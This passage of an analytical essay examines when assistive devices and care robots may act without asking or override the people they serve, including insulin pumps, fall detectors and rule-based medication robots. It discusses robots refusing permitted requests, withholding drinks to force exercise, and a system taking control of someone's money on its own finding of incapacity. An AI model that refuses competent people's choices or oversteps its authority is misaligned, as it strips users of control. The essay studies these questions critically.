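The blind user most needs information about the result that does not come from the agent. Her bank could text her the amount and the recipient, and her phone could read the message aloud. *HANSEL* (2026), which concerns checking an agent's work afterwards, explains that the agent's own summary isn't enough because the user can verify it only by going back to what the agent did. She would have to piece this together herself from links and logs, which is slow with a screen reader.

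Peng and colleagues let Morae's users have a second language model, from a different company, check the screen after a task. This check is more independent than a summary from the first model, though both models could misread the same confusing page. When the stakes were high, as with medication labels or medical reports, blind participants in *Say It My Way* preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools.

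Some checks can happen before anyone uses the agent. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose requiring websites to admit agents that meet certified standards, such as acting only with the user's authorisation, letting her withdraw it and keeping records that others can audit. They support the proposal with an economic model and illustrative simulations, not with results from a working scheme. Certification would spare each user from testing the agent's security herself, but it couldn't show that the agent had picked the flavour she would have wanted.

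The woman with memory loss might also ask her sister to confirm certain actions. Her sister could notice a repeated order that the woman would approve again, but she would also learn how the woman spends her money. The woman could limit this by choosing what her sister sees, such as transfers over £200 but not cat food orders.

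## When is there no time to ask a human?

Waiting for human approval is a useful check only if the action can be delayed. Some assistive devices already act faster than anyone could approve their actions, and their users want them to.

An implanted defibrillator sits under the skin, usually in the chest, and monitors the heart's electrical rhythm. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping, and the person loses consciousness within seconds. The defibrillator detects the fibrillation and gives a shock to restore a normal rhythm. It does this without waiting for the patient's approval, because she would be unable to respond by the time she was asked.

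The defibrillator acts without supervision but decides very little. Her doctor has programmed the heart rate at which it intervenes, how long the fast rhythm must last, and which treatments to try and in what order. She accepted these settings when she agreed to the implant. The device only tests whether her rhythm meets the conditions, so it is automation. It can still mistake a harmless racing heart for a dangerous one and deliver a painful shock that nobody approved at the time.

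A home system that responds to signs that its user may be unwell, or to what Burzagli calls "abnormal behavior", has a far wider choice. It has to judge whether something is wrong and what to do about it, which a doctor or caregiver would call a decision.

Other fast-acting devices have more discretion than the defibrillator but less than the home system.

| Device | What it senses | What it may choose | Who sets the limits | Can the user stop it? |
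|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | Heart rhythm | Whether the rhythm meets the conditions for treatment | Doctor | Not by herself; a clinician can switch off the shocks |
| Automated insulin pump | Glucose under the skin | How much insulin to give, every few minutes | Manufacturer, doctor and user | Yes, by leaving automatic mode or disconnecting the pump |
| Adaptive brain stimulator | Electrical activity in the brain | How strongly to stimulate, within a range | Clinician | Usually, with a handheld controller |
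| Braking wheelchair | Distance to obstacles | When to slow down or stop | Manufacturer, sometimes a therapist | Only if it has an override switch |
| Fall detector | Movement | Whether she has fallen and whether to call | Manufacturer; the user names the contacts | Usually, by cancelling in time |
| Home system that judges her "unwell" | Movement, voice, use of appliances | What counts as unwell and what to do about it | Often nobody, in any detail | Only if she notices and can respond |

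Like the defibrillator, the wheelchair has very few options. At 6 kilometres an hour it travels about 1.7 metres a second, so it could hit a door frame before its user finished reading a warning. But a distance sensor can't distinguish a wall from the table where she wants to eat. Unless she can override the automatic brake, the chair may stop before she reaches the table.

### Hundreds of doses a day

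Few single insulin adjustments are as urgent as a shock to the heart, but there are too many for a person to approve them all. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Catena Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) explains that a sensor measures glucose, a control program predicts its level, most often 30 to 60 minutes ahead, and a pump adjusts the insulin, commonly every five minutes, or 288 times a day.

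Some insulin pump control programs calculate the dose from how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Others use a model of the body to predict the effect of possible doses and pick the one expected to keep glucose closest to the target within fixed safety limits. Because engineers wrote both kinds of rule, much of what these pumps do is automation, even though no human sees a dose before the pump gives it. A pump that learns how its wearer responds to insulin has some discretion, because nobody chose the doses it will settle on. One commercial system, the iLet, needs only the wearer's body weight to start and adapts from there.

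Most systems still require the wearer to enter how much carbohydrate she is about to eat. She therefore helps decide the large dose before a meal and leaves the small corrections to the pump. Some systems have a fixed glucose target and others an adjustable one, with targets ranging from 87 to 180 milligrams per decilitre.

AIDE-T1D, the largest trial designed for older adults with type 1 diabetes, compared three insulin pump systems. Its 82 participants, aged 65 to 86, used each for 12 weeks, in random order. With a pump and sensor that did not adjust insulin automatically, their glucose was too low for 2.57 per cent of the time, or about 37 minutes a day. Automated delivery reduced this to 1.58 per cent, about 23 minutes. A simpler system, which could only suspend insulin when it predicted low glucose, reduced it to 1.67 per cent, about 24 minutes.

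A machine that could only stop insulin delivery produced nine tenths of the reduction in low glucose. When the machine could also increase insulin, glucose stayed in the target range for an extra 8.9 per cent of the time, or about two hours a day, compared with the non-automated pump.

Galeano and colleagues warn that such trials often leave out frail people and those with several illnesses. One small trial, however, recruited 30 adults with type 2 diabetes, about 70 years old on average, who needed nursing support at home because they could not manage several daily injections themselves. Over 12 weeks, those who received automated pumps gained 27.4 percentage points more time in the target range than those who continued injections, or more than six hours a day. With so few participants, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 40 points. Nobody in either group had a severe low.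 Home care services supported both groups, so the result does not show that a pump could replace the nurses.

In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues tested a pump on a larger scale, with 319 people at 21 centres in the United States and Canada over 13 weeks. The pump improved HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over the previous few months, without causing more episodes of low glucose. The manufacturer ran the trial. The American College of Physicians' summary, *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025), also cites a commentary cautioning that the technology requires attentiveness and problem solving. Many people who rely on home nurses are losing these abilities.

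Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery*, pooled nine trials with 714 adults who had type 2 diabetes. Automated delivery increased time in the target glucose range by 18.4 percentage points, an estimate they rate as low certainty. The gain was larger for systems that did not require users to announce meals (23.5 points) than for those that did (13.3 points).

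Only two people in the nine trials had a severe low, both on automated delivery, which is too few for a comparison. In *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy*, a trial with 26 people on dialysis, the one severe low came during the weeks with the automated system but while the automation wasn't running. When a pump stops adjusting the insulin, someone has to notice and take over. Galeano and colleagues point out that poor sight or hearing can keep an older user from noticing an alarm.

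### A stimulator that adjusts itself

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain. Conventional stimulation stays at the same strength until someone changes it. An adaptive device adjusts the strength according to beta activity, a brain rhythm that tends to grow stronger as movement becomes slower and stiffer. A device with two thresholds increases stimulation when the rhythm rises above the upper one, reduces it when the rhythm falls below the lower one, and holds it steady in between. Clinicians choose the signal, the thresholds and the range of permitted strengths.

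The main trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people, aged 62 on average, who were already stable on constant stimulation. Those who could tolerate both a single-threshold and a dual-threshold mode used each for 30 days in random order, without knowing which was which. They could then continue with one for ten months. Participants recorded in a diary the hours when their symptoms were well controlled without troublesome involuntary movements. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that 91 per cent of those assessed in the dual-threshold mode and 79 per cent of those assessed in the single-threshold mode met the trial's goal for these hours.

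A participant could meet the goal without improving, as long as she lost less than two good hours a day compared with constant stimulation, a limit the researchers set after the fact. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review, reports that the analysis behind these percentages also excluded 33.8 per cent of the people who enrolled, because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signal was not good enough. The higher figure is 91 per cent of 40 people, so only a little over half of the original 68 met the goal in that mode. Depending on the mode, adaptive stimulation did better than constant stimulation for roughly 45 to 65 per cent of patients. For the longer follow-up, 43 people chose to keep it.

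The trial therefore supports adaptive stimulation as a reasonable option for people who tolerate it, but is much weaker evidence that it is better. It also shows how much work people must do before the device can act alone. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a study of eight patients, the stimulator sometimes adapted wrongly because of electrical artefacts, which are signals that do not reflect the brain activity of interest. A patient might feel worse without knowing why. She could switch the stimulator off, but her symptoms would return, and only a clinician with access to the recordings could find the cause.

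### One real fall in 39 alarms

There is usually more time to get help after a fall than after a cardiac arrest, but the person may be unable to call for it. About half of older adults who fall can't get up without help, according to *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, and a long wait on the floor can cause muscle damage and dehydration. A wearable detector measures acceleration, and its program has to use the readings to distinguish a rare fall from thousands of ordinary movements, such as dropping into an armchair.

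Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a woman falls once a year, and that her detector catches 95 per cent of falls and gives one false alarm every ten days. The share of alarms that are real is

*fs* / (*fs* + *n*),

where *f* is the number of falls a year, *s* is the proportion the detector catches and *n* is the number of false alarms a year. Here that is 0.95 / (0.95 + 36.5), or about one in 39. A detector that misses only one fall in 20 would still be wrong nearly every time it went off.

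Detectors in real homes have done worse. In *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor*, 16 older people wore a prototype for 15,500 hours in total. It caught 12 of their 15 falls and gave 0.049 false alarms per hour, or more than one per 24 hours of wear. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* describes a home system that caught 92 per cent of falls and gave 0.65 false alarms a day. The table applies these rates to the same woman, assuming she wears the prototype for 16 hours a day.

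| Detector | Falls a year | Falls caught | False alarms a year | Real falls among alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1 | 95% | 37 | 1 in 39 |
| Multiple sclerosis system | 1 | 92% | 237 | 1 in 259 |
| Long-term prototype | 1 | 80% | 286 | 1 in 359 |
| Long-term prototype, at its own wearers' rate of falling | 5.7 | 80% | 286 | 1 in 64 |

The last two rows describe the same device. Its alarms are more than five times as likely to be real for people who fall often, so a detector that is useful to them may be a nuisance to someone who falls less. *Ethical framework of assistive devices* (Mansouri, Goher and Hosseini, 2017) puts the proportion of people over 65 who fall in a given year at one in three. For many buyers, an alarm would therefore be even less likely to be real than the figure for one fall a year suggests.

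This problem is hard to see in laboratory results. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* lists a device that scored 100 per cent, but the test consisted of 35 simulated falls and 70 other actions by seven participants. A person performs far more than 70 other actions in a real day. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* gives the example of a detector that correctly ignored 95.5 per cent of the movements that were not falls, which still meant more than five false alarms an hour.

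Some alarms that researchers count as false may be real, though. Lipsitz, Tchalla and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of an Automated Falls Detection Device in Nursing Home Residents*, compared 128 falls recorded by a device with nursing staff's reports. Only 17 matched, so they classed the other 111 as false. But staff miss falls too. In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, a study of people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions, routine reporting captured only 28.4 per cent of the falls that video confirmed. If staff in Lipsitz's nursing homes had missed falls at the same rate, the 17 matches would imply about 60 real falls, and nearly half the device's alarms would have been right. The two settings may differ a great deal, but the calculation shows how much a false alarm rate depends on how completely staff report falls.

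### What should an alarm set off?

When only one alarm in 39 is a real fall, a response is worthwhile only if reaching the woman after a real fall does at least 38 times as much good as responding to a false alarm does harm. Asking her aloud whether she is all right easily meets this condition, since it takes a few seconds. Ringing a neighbour about three times a month may meet it at first, but after a year of mostly false alarms, the neighbour may stop hurrying.

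Sending an ambulance straight away is harder to justify, because most real falls do not need one. *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities* cites nearly 36 million falls a year among older adults, of which 3 million, or one in 12, require emergency care. At that rate, only about one in 470 of the woman's alarms would come from a fall that needed an ambulance. heise online's *Google Pixel Watch 3 detects cardiac arrest and alerts rescuers* reports a warning from the Björn Steiger Foundation, a German organisation, that false calls from smartwatch fall detection tie up emergency services that someone else may need.

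A system that unlocked the front door at every alarm could lock it again, but it would still leave the house open about 37 times a year, mostly when nobody was coming to help. It would make more sense to unlock the door only once a neighbour or an ambulance crew had arrived.

The odds improve if the system asks the woman first and takes further action only if she does not answer. Google's Pixel Watch 3 does this when it detects a possible cardiac arrest. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) describes three tests that must all succeed before the watch does anything. The watch looks for a sudden drop in the pulse signal while the arm is still, estimates the probability that the pulse has stopped, and turns on more lights and sensors to look for a weak pulse. To collect data on real loss of pulse, the researchers had people with implanted defibrillators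 wear the watch during a scheduled test that briefly stopped their hearts.

If all three tests point to a lost pulse, the watch vibrates and shows a message, then adds a sound. The wearer can cancel by pressing a button or moving her arm deliberately. After 35 seconds without a response, the watch tries to call the emergency services. In one study these check-ins appeared 16 times, and responsive wearers cancelled 15 of them.

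If a fall detector's check-ins worked equally well, the woman's 36.5 false alarms a year would lead to only about 2.3 calls for help. If she also cancelled the alarm after the half of her falls from which she can get up, about one call in six would come from a fall that had left her on the floor, and a neighbour could reasonably respond to every call. The estimate is optimistic for someone who is hard of hearing, takes the device off in the bath or cannot find the button.

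The woman who didn't answer the painkiller dispenser might only have been asleep. A person whose heart has stopped can't answer, so silence is evidence of cardiac arrest. Silence is weaker evidence of a fall, because people who have fallen can often speak and people who haven't may still fail to reply.

The watch made only one mistaken call in about 21.7 years of wear. At that rate, a million wearers would produce roughly 46,000 such calls a year, although an estimate based on a single call is very uncertain. The watch also misses cases, and *Automated loss of pulse detection on a consumer smartwatch* gives a detection rate of 67 per cent in simulated cardiac arrests. Google does not intend the feature for people with existing heart conditions, which excludes many of the older people who might want it most.

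### When may a machine act first?

A machine is most justified in acting before it asks a human when delay would do harm, it has few options, the person has agreed in advance, a mistake can be corrected, and someone learns what it did, though each of these conditions can fail.

A device has reason to act without asking a human when the situation is urgent. According to Shah and Sunshine, the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10 per cent for every minute without resuscitation, so a watch that waited for a relative's opinion would be useless. A refrigerator that has stayed shut for two days may also be a sign of something serious, but there is time for a telephone call. Acting quickly also helps only if the reading is correct. Galeano and colleagues note that paracetamol can make some glucose sensors read too high. A pump that responds quickly to such a reading gives insulin the wearer does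 not need, and waiting for a second measurement would be safer.

Limiting a machine to one action reduces what it can do wrong, as the pump that could only suspend insulin shows, but that action can still be the wrong one. A wheelchair that can only intervene by stopping would leave its user in traffic if its sensors picked up a raised kerb while she was crossing a road. She needs to be able to override the brake, and the designers need to consider in advance where stopping is dangerous.

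A patient who consents to a defibrillator chooses its shocks in advance, because she cannot choose when she needs one. That consent can go out of date. A man who accepted a defibrillator at 60 may be dying of cancer at 75, and the device will go on shocking him in his last hours unless someone has asked whether he still wants it and a clinician has switched the shocks off. Burzagli notes that, without consent, the law allows a system to replace a person's decision only in an emergency. If the person has clearly refused, acting anyway needs a stronger justification than the need to act quickly.

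Nobody can take back a shock or a dose of insulin, but both can be justified because doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm, as when a cardiac arrest goes untreated. Insulin pumps reduce the risk by giving small doses. If one dose is slightly too large, the pump can withhold the next, and the wearer can eat something sugary. This protection fails if the wearer is asleep and the sensor keeps reading too high, because the pump then keeps giving too much insulin.

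A report afterwards allows people to correct the machine, but only if it reaches someone who can use it. A woman with memory loss may read that her fall detector rang the neighbour and soon forget it. Few people would read a list of 288 insulin adjustments a day, but a doctor could act on a weekly note that glucose had fallen too low on three nights. A fall detector also can't report the falls it missed, so someone still has to ask the woman whether she has fallen, and look for bruises if she doesn't remember.

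## May a system overrule a person who can decide for herself?

A defibrillator gives its shock without asking because there is no time to ask. With a care robot, the person has often had time to think and has said what she wants, but it may be bad for her. If the robot disregards her instruction, it overrides her, and urgency can't justify that.

Suppose a man with diabetes, who injects insulin before meals and cannot walk as far as the kitchen, asks his care robot for a slice of chocolate cake after lunch. Falcone and Castelfranchi, whose theory of delegation also covers helpers that depart from a request, distinguish five kinds of help the robot could give him.

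| Kind of help | What the helper does | What the man gets |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the person asked for | A slice of the chocolate cake |
| Overhelp | More than the person asked for, without changing the plan | The slice, and the coffee he usually has with it |
| Critical help | Achieves the same result in a different way | A slice of sugar-free chocolate cake |
| Critical overhelp | Does more than the person asked for and also changes the plan | The sugar-free slice and the coffee |
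| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the person did not take into account, in place of the request | An apple and no cake |

Whether the sugar-free cake achieves the same result depends on why he asked. It does if he wanted something chocolatey after lunch, but not if he wanted the cake his granddaughter baked for his birthday. The robot should also tell him about the switch so that he can correct it.

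Falcone and Castelfranchi do not treat these departures from a person's request as faults. People often know less than their helpers about the circumstances, so they may ask for something impossible, useless or dangerous to their other goals. In those cases, a helper that does exactly what they ask serves them badly.

Suppose the man asks for cake because his hands are shaking and he knows his blood sugar is too low. The fat in cake slows the absorption of sugar, so he would recover faster if the robot brought him fruit juice. A robot programmed never to give sweet things to people with diabetes would respond worst, because it would refuse him both.

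*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to cross a road when a car is coming. The owner presumably wants to get across alive and doesn't know about the car. By staying put, the robot disobeys the command but serves the owner's purpose.

### When the person objects

According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, most departures from a person's instructions cause no conflict because the person has entitled the helper to make them, meaning that both sides know she is committed not to oppose the helper's initiative or be surprised by it. For instance, a man may have entitled his robot to bring cake with his coffee, but not to withhold the cake.

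He could object to the apple because he injected extra insulin before lunch to cover the cake, and eating only an apple could make his blood sugar fall too low. He could object to the sugar-free slice because he knows from experience that the sweetener gives him stomach pains. In both cases the robot is mistaken about what will happen, and better information would correct the mistake.

But he could also accept everything the robot has inferred about his blood sugar and still say the choice isn't the robot's to make. Falcone and Castelfranchi recognise this kind of conflict, over role and status, but say it goes beyond their analysis of plans. Their theory can be used to classify bringing the apple as hyper-critical help, but not to decide whether the robot had the authority to bring it.

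Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, without her consent, for her own good. Many refusals by machines are not paternalistic. In two examples from *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, a nurse robot sets aside a request for water because another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest, and a robot taxi refuses to make an illegal U-turn. An assistant that refuses to fetch its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic is much closer to paternalism, unless he asked it to help him stop drinking.

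The *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) describes a care home resident asking a robot to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes. It recommends that a robot "intelligently disobey" requests with undesirable implications, explain its reason and suggest an alternative if it can. An explanation lets the resident correct a mistake, for example by saying that the bag contains only his glasses. But if he does want the cigarettes, the explanation doesn't show that the robot was entitled to refuse. Other residents' safety might justify a refusal in a care home, but that argument is weaker if he lives alone.

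Hyper-critical help serves an interest that the person "did not take into account", and this definition suggests how far a robot may go with a competent adult. If the man has forgotten that cake will raise his blood sugar, the robot can remind him and let him choose again. If he answers that he knows and wants the cake anyway, he has taken his blood sugar into account. The robot should then bring the cake, because it can only disagree with him about how much his blood sugar matters.

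### Autonomy before safety

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, reach a similar position from a more general argument. They list six values for the design of care robots: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. They argue that autonomy should normally come first when these conflict, because older people are no less adult than younger people, and adults may make their own mistakes. Being slow or forgetful doesn't remove that right, since younger people who are slow or forgetful keep it.

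Sorell and Draper give the example of a person who would rather be bruised for a week than stay in her chair or use a walking frame. They argue that people let a middle-aged adult take such a risk, so a robot should let her take it too, and she should be able to switch off its reminders about the frame. They accept that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90. But they want a high threshold for intervention, because a very cautious robot could leave an older person with hardly any choices of her own.

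At the other extreme, they discuss an example from the computer scientists Amanda and Noel Sharkey, in which a man tells a lifting robot to drop him from a high balcony. The robot should refuse even if he has thought his decision through, because it could not normally tell whether he had. This argument depends on both the robot's ignorance and the size of the harm, so it wouldn't justify refusing the cake, where the harm is small even if the robot misjudges the person's state of mind.

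Sorell and Draper place excessive eating, drinking and smoking between these extremes and do not give a rule for them. Any rule based on major harm is hard to apply to smoking, because a single cigarette does little damage but thirty years of smoking may kill. A robot that assessed each request separately would never refuse to fetch cigarettes, while one that added up the expected damage might refuse the first packet. Sorell and Draper's comparison with younger adults supports fetching them, since a competent person of 50 may smoke at home despite the risk.

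A robot's refusal can be more serious than a friend's. If a friend won't buy cigarettes for a man of 50, the man can walk to the shop himself. A man who can't reach the kitchen has the same right to decide, but a refusal by his only helper amounts to a ban. A nurse might still decline because she doesn't want to take part in harming him. A robot has no conscience to protect, so its refusal needs some other justification.

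Some people would give carers more say because carers may have to look after someone who takes a risk and is injured. Sorell and Draper are not persuaded that competent older people overburden their carers, and they put the burden of proof on carers who want a veto. However, their framework assumes only moderate physical disability and nearly intact cognitive abilities, so it does not settle what carers may ask of someone who needs help day and night.

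### No drinks until you walk

A robot can also pressure someone by withholding one service until she accepts another. Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021) write in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* that the Sharkeys warn of robots programmed to refuse all other tasks until a patient has taken her medicine. This goes further than refusing to bring cake, which is declining to help with something the robot classifies as harmful, because it uses the patient's dependence on the robot to change her mind about something else.

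*Identification and discussion of relevant ethical norms for the development and use* (Draper and Sorell, 2012) presents a scenario for focus groups that raises the same problem. Marie, who is 78, has leg ulcers that will heal better if she moves about. Her robot suggests several times a day that they walk to the window. She usually ignores it because walking is uncomfortable and she is afraid of falling. She has the robot fetch her drinks, and she tells the nurse that she moves more than she does. Should the robot turn off her television until she walks, or refuse to fetch a drink unless she comes to the kitchen with it? May the nurse ask the robot how much Marie really moves?

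The television has nothing to do with Marie's leg, so turning it off would be a punishment. Refusing to fetch the drink is harder to judge, because walking to the kitchen is part of her treatment and she can do it. In 2012 Draper and Sorell wrote that a robot would not be working with its user's autonomy if it refused to do things she could reasonably do for herself. By 2014 they had softened this to say that such a refusal would not necessarily work against her autonomy. They suggest that the answer may depend on what she agreed to when the robot came into her home.

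Marie's agreement would matter if she had said, "Make me walk for my drinks, or I'll never do it." It would matter much less if she had accepted a general exercise programme to get a robot that could carry things. A state-funded exercise machine can be sent back if she doesn't use it, as Sorell and Draper point out, but sending back a care robot would also deprive her of its other services, so she might agree to conditions she dislikes. Neither having to walk for her drinks nor the risk of losing the robot would reduce her fear of falling, but a robot that steadied her on the way to the window might.

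Austria's Bioethics Commission, in *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018), proposes a test for such restrictions. It takes up the Sharkeys' examples of a robot that turns off a forgotten hot plate, stops someone climbing on a shaky chair, takes away rich food or prevents a third glass of wine. For the commission, the crucial question is whether the person consented to the restriction and can change it. If she can't, someone has to show that the danger justifies limiting her freedom.

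The commission also compares the robot with an authoritarian nurse who accepts no objections. The nurse's control is at least visible, while a restriction built into software may operate without the person's knowledge. Marie can argue with a nurse who won't bring her water, but if the robot stops offering drinks in the afternoon, she may not know that anyone decided this.

### A rule for refused medicine

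The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson have tried to give a robot an explicit rule for when to stop insisting. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a version of their best-known problem, in which a robot reminds a resident to take her medicine. She postpones the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she has not taken the pills.

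The robot could remind her again to take her pills, accept her refusal, or notify someone, such as her doctor. Another reminder would help if the telephone distracted her, but she may have decided against the pills and pressed the button to stop the noise.

The Andersons' method treats the choice as a conflict between prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. The robot should prevent harm and do the patient good, but also respect her autonomy. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson) proposes deriving the balance between such duties from cases on which ethicists agree. *MedEthEx* (Anderson, 2006) presented an earlier program that also learned principles from such cases, but used them to advise health care workers. In the reminder, the principle guides the machine's own actions.

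The table illustrates this with invented numbers for only two duties and two options. Each option gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. The table also gives the verdict that ethicists might reach in each case.

| Missed medicine | Option | Preventing harm | Respecting autonomy | Ethicists prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | Accept the refusal | 0 | +1 | Yes |
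| Painkiller | Notify the doctor | 0 | −2 | No |
| Heart medicine | Accept the refusal | −2 | +1 | No |
| Heart medicine | Notify the doctor | +2 | −2 | Yes |

The program compares the options by subtracting their scores. In both cases, notifying the doctor instead of accepting the refusal costs 3 points for autonomy. For preventing harm, it gains nothing with the painkiller and 4 points with the heart medicine. The program then uses inductive logic programming, a technique that infers general rules from examples, to find a rule that fits every verdict. One candidate is

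notify the doctor if harm(notify) − harm(accept) ≥ *t*.

This fits both cases whether *t* is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Suppose she misses a blood pressure tablet, and notifying the doctor would gain 2 points. The robot should notify the doctor if *t* is 1 or 2, and accept her refusal if it is 3 or 4. The ethicists must judge this case too, and their verdict narrows the range. A lower threshold could trigger a second reminder, which is less intrusive than a call to the doctor. If the danger from a missed dose grows during the day, the same rules could produce a reminder at noon and a call in the evening.

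The Andersons tried the idea on Nao, a small humanoid robot that can carry a pill bottle. The trade site AZoRobotics reports that the robot backs off if missing the dose carries little risk, for example if the drug is a painkiller.

They later generalised the method in GenEth, a program that builds principles through a dialogue with ethicists. *GENETH* describes comparing all of a system's possible actions to find the most ethically preferable one at any moment. In a test with 140 questions, five ethicists agreed with the program's judgement on 123, or about 88 per cent. But 60 per cent of the questions came from cases used to train the program, and one of the ethicists had worked on the project.

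Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) then applied the method to an eldercare robot, both simulated and physical. They add that the principles can be used to justify the robot's actions. If Marie asks why it called the nurse, someone could show her the rule and the cases behind it, which isn't possible with most software.

### What the scores leave out

Suppose Marie's blood pressure tablets make her dizzy, and she fears a fall more than a stroke. She understands the risk and refuses to take them. In the Andersons' scheme, her refusal affects the score for respecting autonomy, and the robot weighs that score against the harm. But the ethicists whose verdicts fixed *t* decided how much harm outweighs her refusal. Agreement among ethicists can show that the rule represents their judgement accurately, but not that their judgement should prevail over hers.

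None of the scheme's three outputs forces her to swallow anything, and a second reminder is usually harmless. But notifying the doctor reveals a decision she may have wanted to keep private. Sorell and Draper think a robot should not normally report on its user without her permission, though they allow exceptions, such as some falls.

Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, discuss a patient who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. They say that the learned principle should resolve such dilemmas. They also say that if the doctor has told the robot to contact her when the patient drinks more than a certain amount, it should do so and not give him the wine. The doctor might give this instruction because drinking that much could mean he is becoming depressed or could interact dangerously with his medicines.

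The doctor specified in advance when the robot should act and what it should do, so this part of its behaviour is automation carried out on her authority. But she asked only for a call, and the Andersons' robot also refuses the patient the wine. The Andersons don't mention whether he agreed to the call or the refusal. A dangerous interaction is a good reason to warn him, and perhaps to call the doctor if he has allowed it, but overriding him needs a separate justification.

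The learned principle therefore obscures the question of who has the authority to decide by treating it as a question of weight. The method could still be useful if the patient helped set the weights. Marie might agree with her doctor that the robot should accept any refusal of the blood pressure tablet, but ring the surgery if she misses her antibiotics twice. The robot would then be calling on her authority, even if the call annoyed her that day.

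### Binding one's future self

People sometimes want help resisting what they will want later. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be released. Suppose a woman who is giving up smoking tells her robot on Sunday not to fetch her cigarettes, even if she asks. If she asks on Wednesday and the robot refuses, it overrides Wednesday's instruction to follow Sunday's.

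Sorell and Draper define autonomy as being able to set goals in life and choose the means, and the limit is a means she chose. She expected a day like Wednesday, and the limit is useless if it disappears the moment she feels a craving. Refusing her any such arrangement would also be paternalistic, in a way, because it would assume she can't be trusted to manage her own weaknesses.

But Odysseus knew that the danger would end once the ship had passed the Sirens, and the crew could then untie him. A limit stored in a robot's memory may never expire. The woman may also have a new reason to change her mind on Wednesday. If she has just learned that she has a few months to live, she may no longer see the point of quitting. A robot could easily mistake her change of mind for the craving she warned it about.

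Under the Bioethics Commission's test, the robot controls her if she can't change the restriction, even though she consented to it. But if she can change it instantly, the robot offers little more than a reminder.

A delay would avoid both problems in many cases. She could cancel the limit on Wednesday afternoon, and the robot would start fetching cigarettes on Thursday afternoon. A craving may have passed by then, while a real change of mind probably won't have. She should choose the length of the delay when she sets the limit, and the limit should expire after a few months unless she renews it. It should also restrict only the robot's help, so the robot wouldn't lock a cupboard or turn away a friend who brings her a packet.

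The limit needs exceptions too. The man with diabetes might ask his robot to allow him only one slice of cake a day, but he can't wait until tomorrow for sugar if his blood glucose is dangerously low. The instruction also has to be his own. If his daughter entered it while setting up the robot, she is controlling him, even if the limit is sensible.

The wording of the limit also matters. If he tells the robot "No more than one slice a day," it only has to count, and he can reasonably ask it to hold him to that limit, provided he can cancel the limit after a delay. "Don't let me eat too much" leaves the robot to decide how much is too much, and he may disagree with its decision, for example at his birthday party. In that case, the robot should tell him when he seems to have had enough and leave the choice to him.

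If he had dementia, even a delay might not show whether he had really changed his mind.

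## Can a system decide for someone who has lost the capacity to decide?

Suppose the man with diabetes develops dementia and asks his care robot for a third slice of cake because he has forgotten the first two. When he could weigh the risk himself, the robot had no authority to refuse him. Whether it has that authority now depends on whether he can currently make this particular decision. His diagnosis alone doesn't settle that, because people with dementia can still make many decisions.

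### One decision at a time

Like the man at the stove, he may have capacity for one decision and not for another. He may be unable to work out his insulin dose but able to decide about the cake, if someone reminds him of the first two slices and he can keep them in mind while he thinks. Nordgren (2017) points out in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* that capacity can also vary over time.

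The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that adults have capacity. Others must try to help a person decide before treating them as unable to, and an unwise choice does not prove incapacity. A person can have capacity even if they retain the relevant facts only briefly.

Capacity can change within a day. *Ethics, design, and implementation criteria of digital assistive technologies* (Köhler, Perry and colleagues, 2024) points out that people with dementia who become disoriented feel anxious and confused, which may affect their ability to decide. An assessment on Monday evening doesn't settle what someone can decide on Tuesday morning. Outside an emergency, it is often better to wait and ask again than to decide for the person. A home system could learn when the person is usually most alert and save its questions until then.

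### A machine that certifies its own power

Suppose a system monitors how a woman speaks and pays her bills, and takes over her payments once it determines that she can't manage them. Its authority over her money then rests on its own finding that she lacks capacity. If that finding is wrong, she will probably protest, which would normally expose the mistake, but the system may treat her protest as further evidence of confusion.

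Even a fairly accurate system could wrongly take control of money from almost everyone it assesses. If it assesses a capable woman daily and wrongly finds her incapable on one day in a hundred, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97 per cent. If each day's assessment replaces the last, a mistake usually takes away her control for one day. But if the system doesn't return control until somebody intervenes, she will almost certainly lose control of her money within the year and have to wait for that intervention to get it back.

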